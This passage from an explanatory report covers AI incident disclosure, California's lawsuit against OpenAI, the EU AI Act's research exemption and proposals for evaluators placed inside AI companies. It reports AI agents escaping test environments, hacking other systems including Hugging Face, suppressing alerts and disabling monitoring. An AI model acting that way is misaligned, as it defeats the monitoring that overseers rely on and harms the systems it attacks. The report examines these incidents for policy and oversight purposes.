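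Both groups would publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Charnock and colleagues also suggest delaying the release of some facts or reporting proportions instead of raw amounts. These measures answer much of the objection, but a state office that holds several companies' security details becomes a new target for the same thieves. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to give access only to staff who need the information. The public must also rely on officials to understand the confidential reports and act on them.

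A company can disclose some useful facts with little risk of helping thieves or rivals. For example, Anthropic's figures show that people read few of its agents' flagged records. The public can learn a good deal from these figures about how closely people supervise the agents, without learning any passwords or training methods.

### California's case against OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in was regulators' first large test. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state had ordered OpenAI to produce evidence. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November.

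The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws at the top. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither depends on whether OpenAI had released the model. The state argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and misled people by promising strict controls and constant oversight. General laws can therefore apply to an internal model, but the state invoked them in this case after the model had attacked another company.

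The complaint also shows that a regulator with the power to demand information may still learn little. It alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state has not published the full list, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the undisclosed incidents were serious.

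OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. Its detailed report and the outside investigation partly support this claim. But Boone also reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This conduct comes closer than the break-in to meeting SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, though the state would still have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

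No court has yet ruled on the claims. Xinhua reports a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's business arm. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though the state could count violations in other ways. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits from the disputed practices, would probably matter more to the company.

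### The research exemption in Europe

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

OpenAI could reasonably argue this under Article 2(8), because it was testing the models' abilities and never intended to release the model that ran most of the agents.

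But about 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also supplies to customers. If that model was already on the European market, the tests came after its release. Some OpenAI staff were also using the internal research model. If they used it for ordinary work, the company may already have put it into service, and calling a later experiment a test would not change that. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions either. OpenAI can argue that it meant to keep the agents isolated, so lawyers would have to settle whether an accidental escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one.

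A broad exemption from the Act would cover much of the work in which internal models have caused trouble so far. A very narrow one could make a company seek legal advice before every small experiment. Regulators could avoid both problems by exempting limited tests but applying the Act once a model has wide access to company systems or does regular work.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In November Dario Amodei proposed a law that would place outside evaluators inside frontier companies, require risk assessments, and let the government block dangerous training. None of this is law yet. Anthropic already gives METR staff access to its offices, but under an agreement it negotiated.

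Evaluators who work at a company every day could notice gradual changes that don't appear in a quarterly summary. They could ask engineers why they ignored an alert, and compare a report with the records behind it. They would be most useful if the law let them choose their own questions, run unreleased models and report to a regulator without the company's approval.

A company's own auditors can do part of this work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Code already requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management. Internal auditors can see sensitive records without taking them out of the company. But they usually report to its board, so they are little help if the board or the chief executive is the problem.

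David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", an industry's use of regulation to serve its own interests. The largest companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors, and they may help write the rules. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt small developers, but evaluators could still become too friendly with the companies they inspect. To prevent this, a regulator might need to pay the evaluators and move them between companies.

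The evaluators would also make the government more powerful. After the June order against Fable 5, companies have reason to fear that officials could use inside knowledge to restrict a model without publishing their reasons. A law could require officials to give written reasons and let companies appeal quickly to a court, while still letting officials stop a dangerous test at once.
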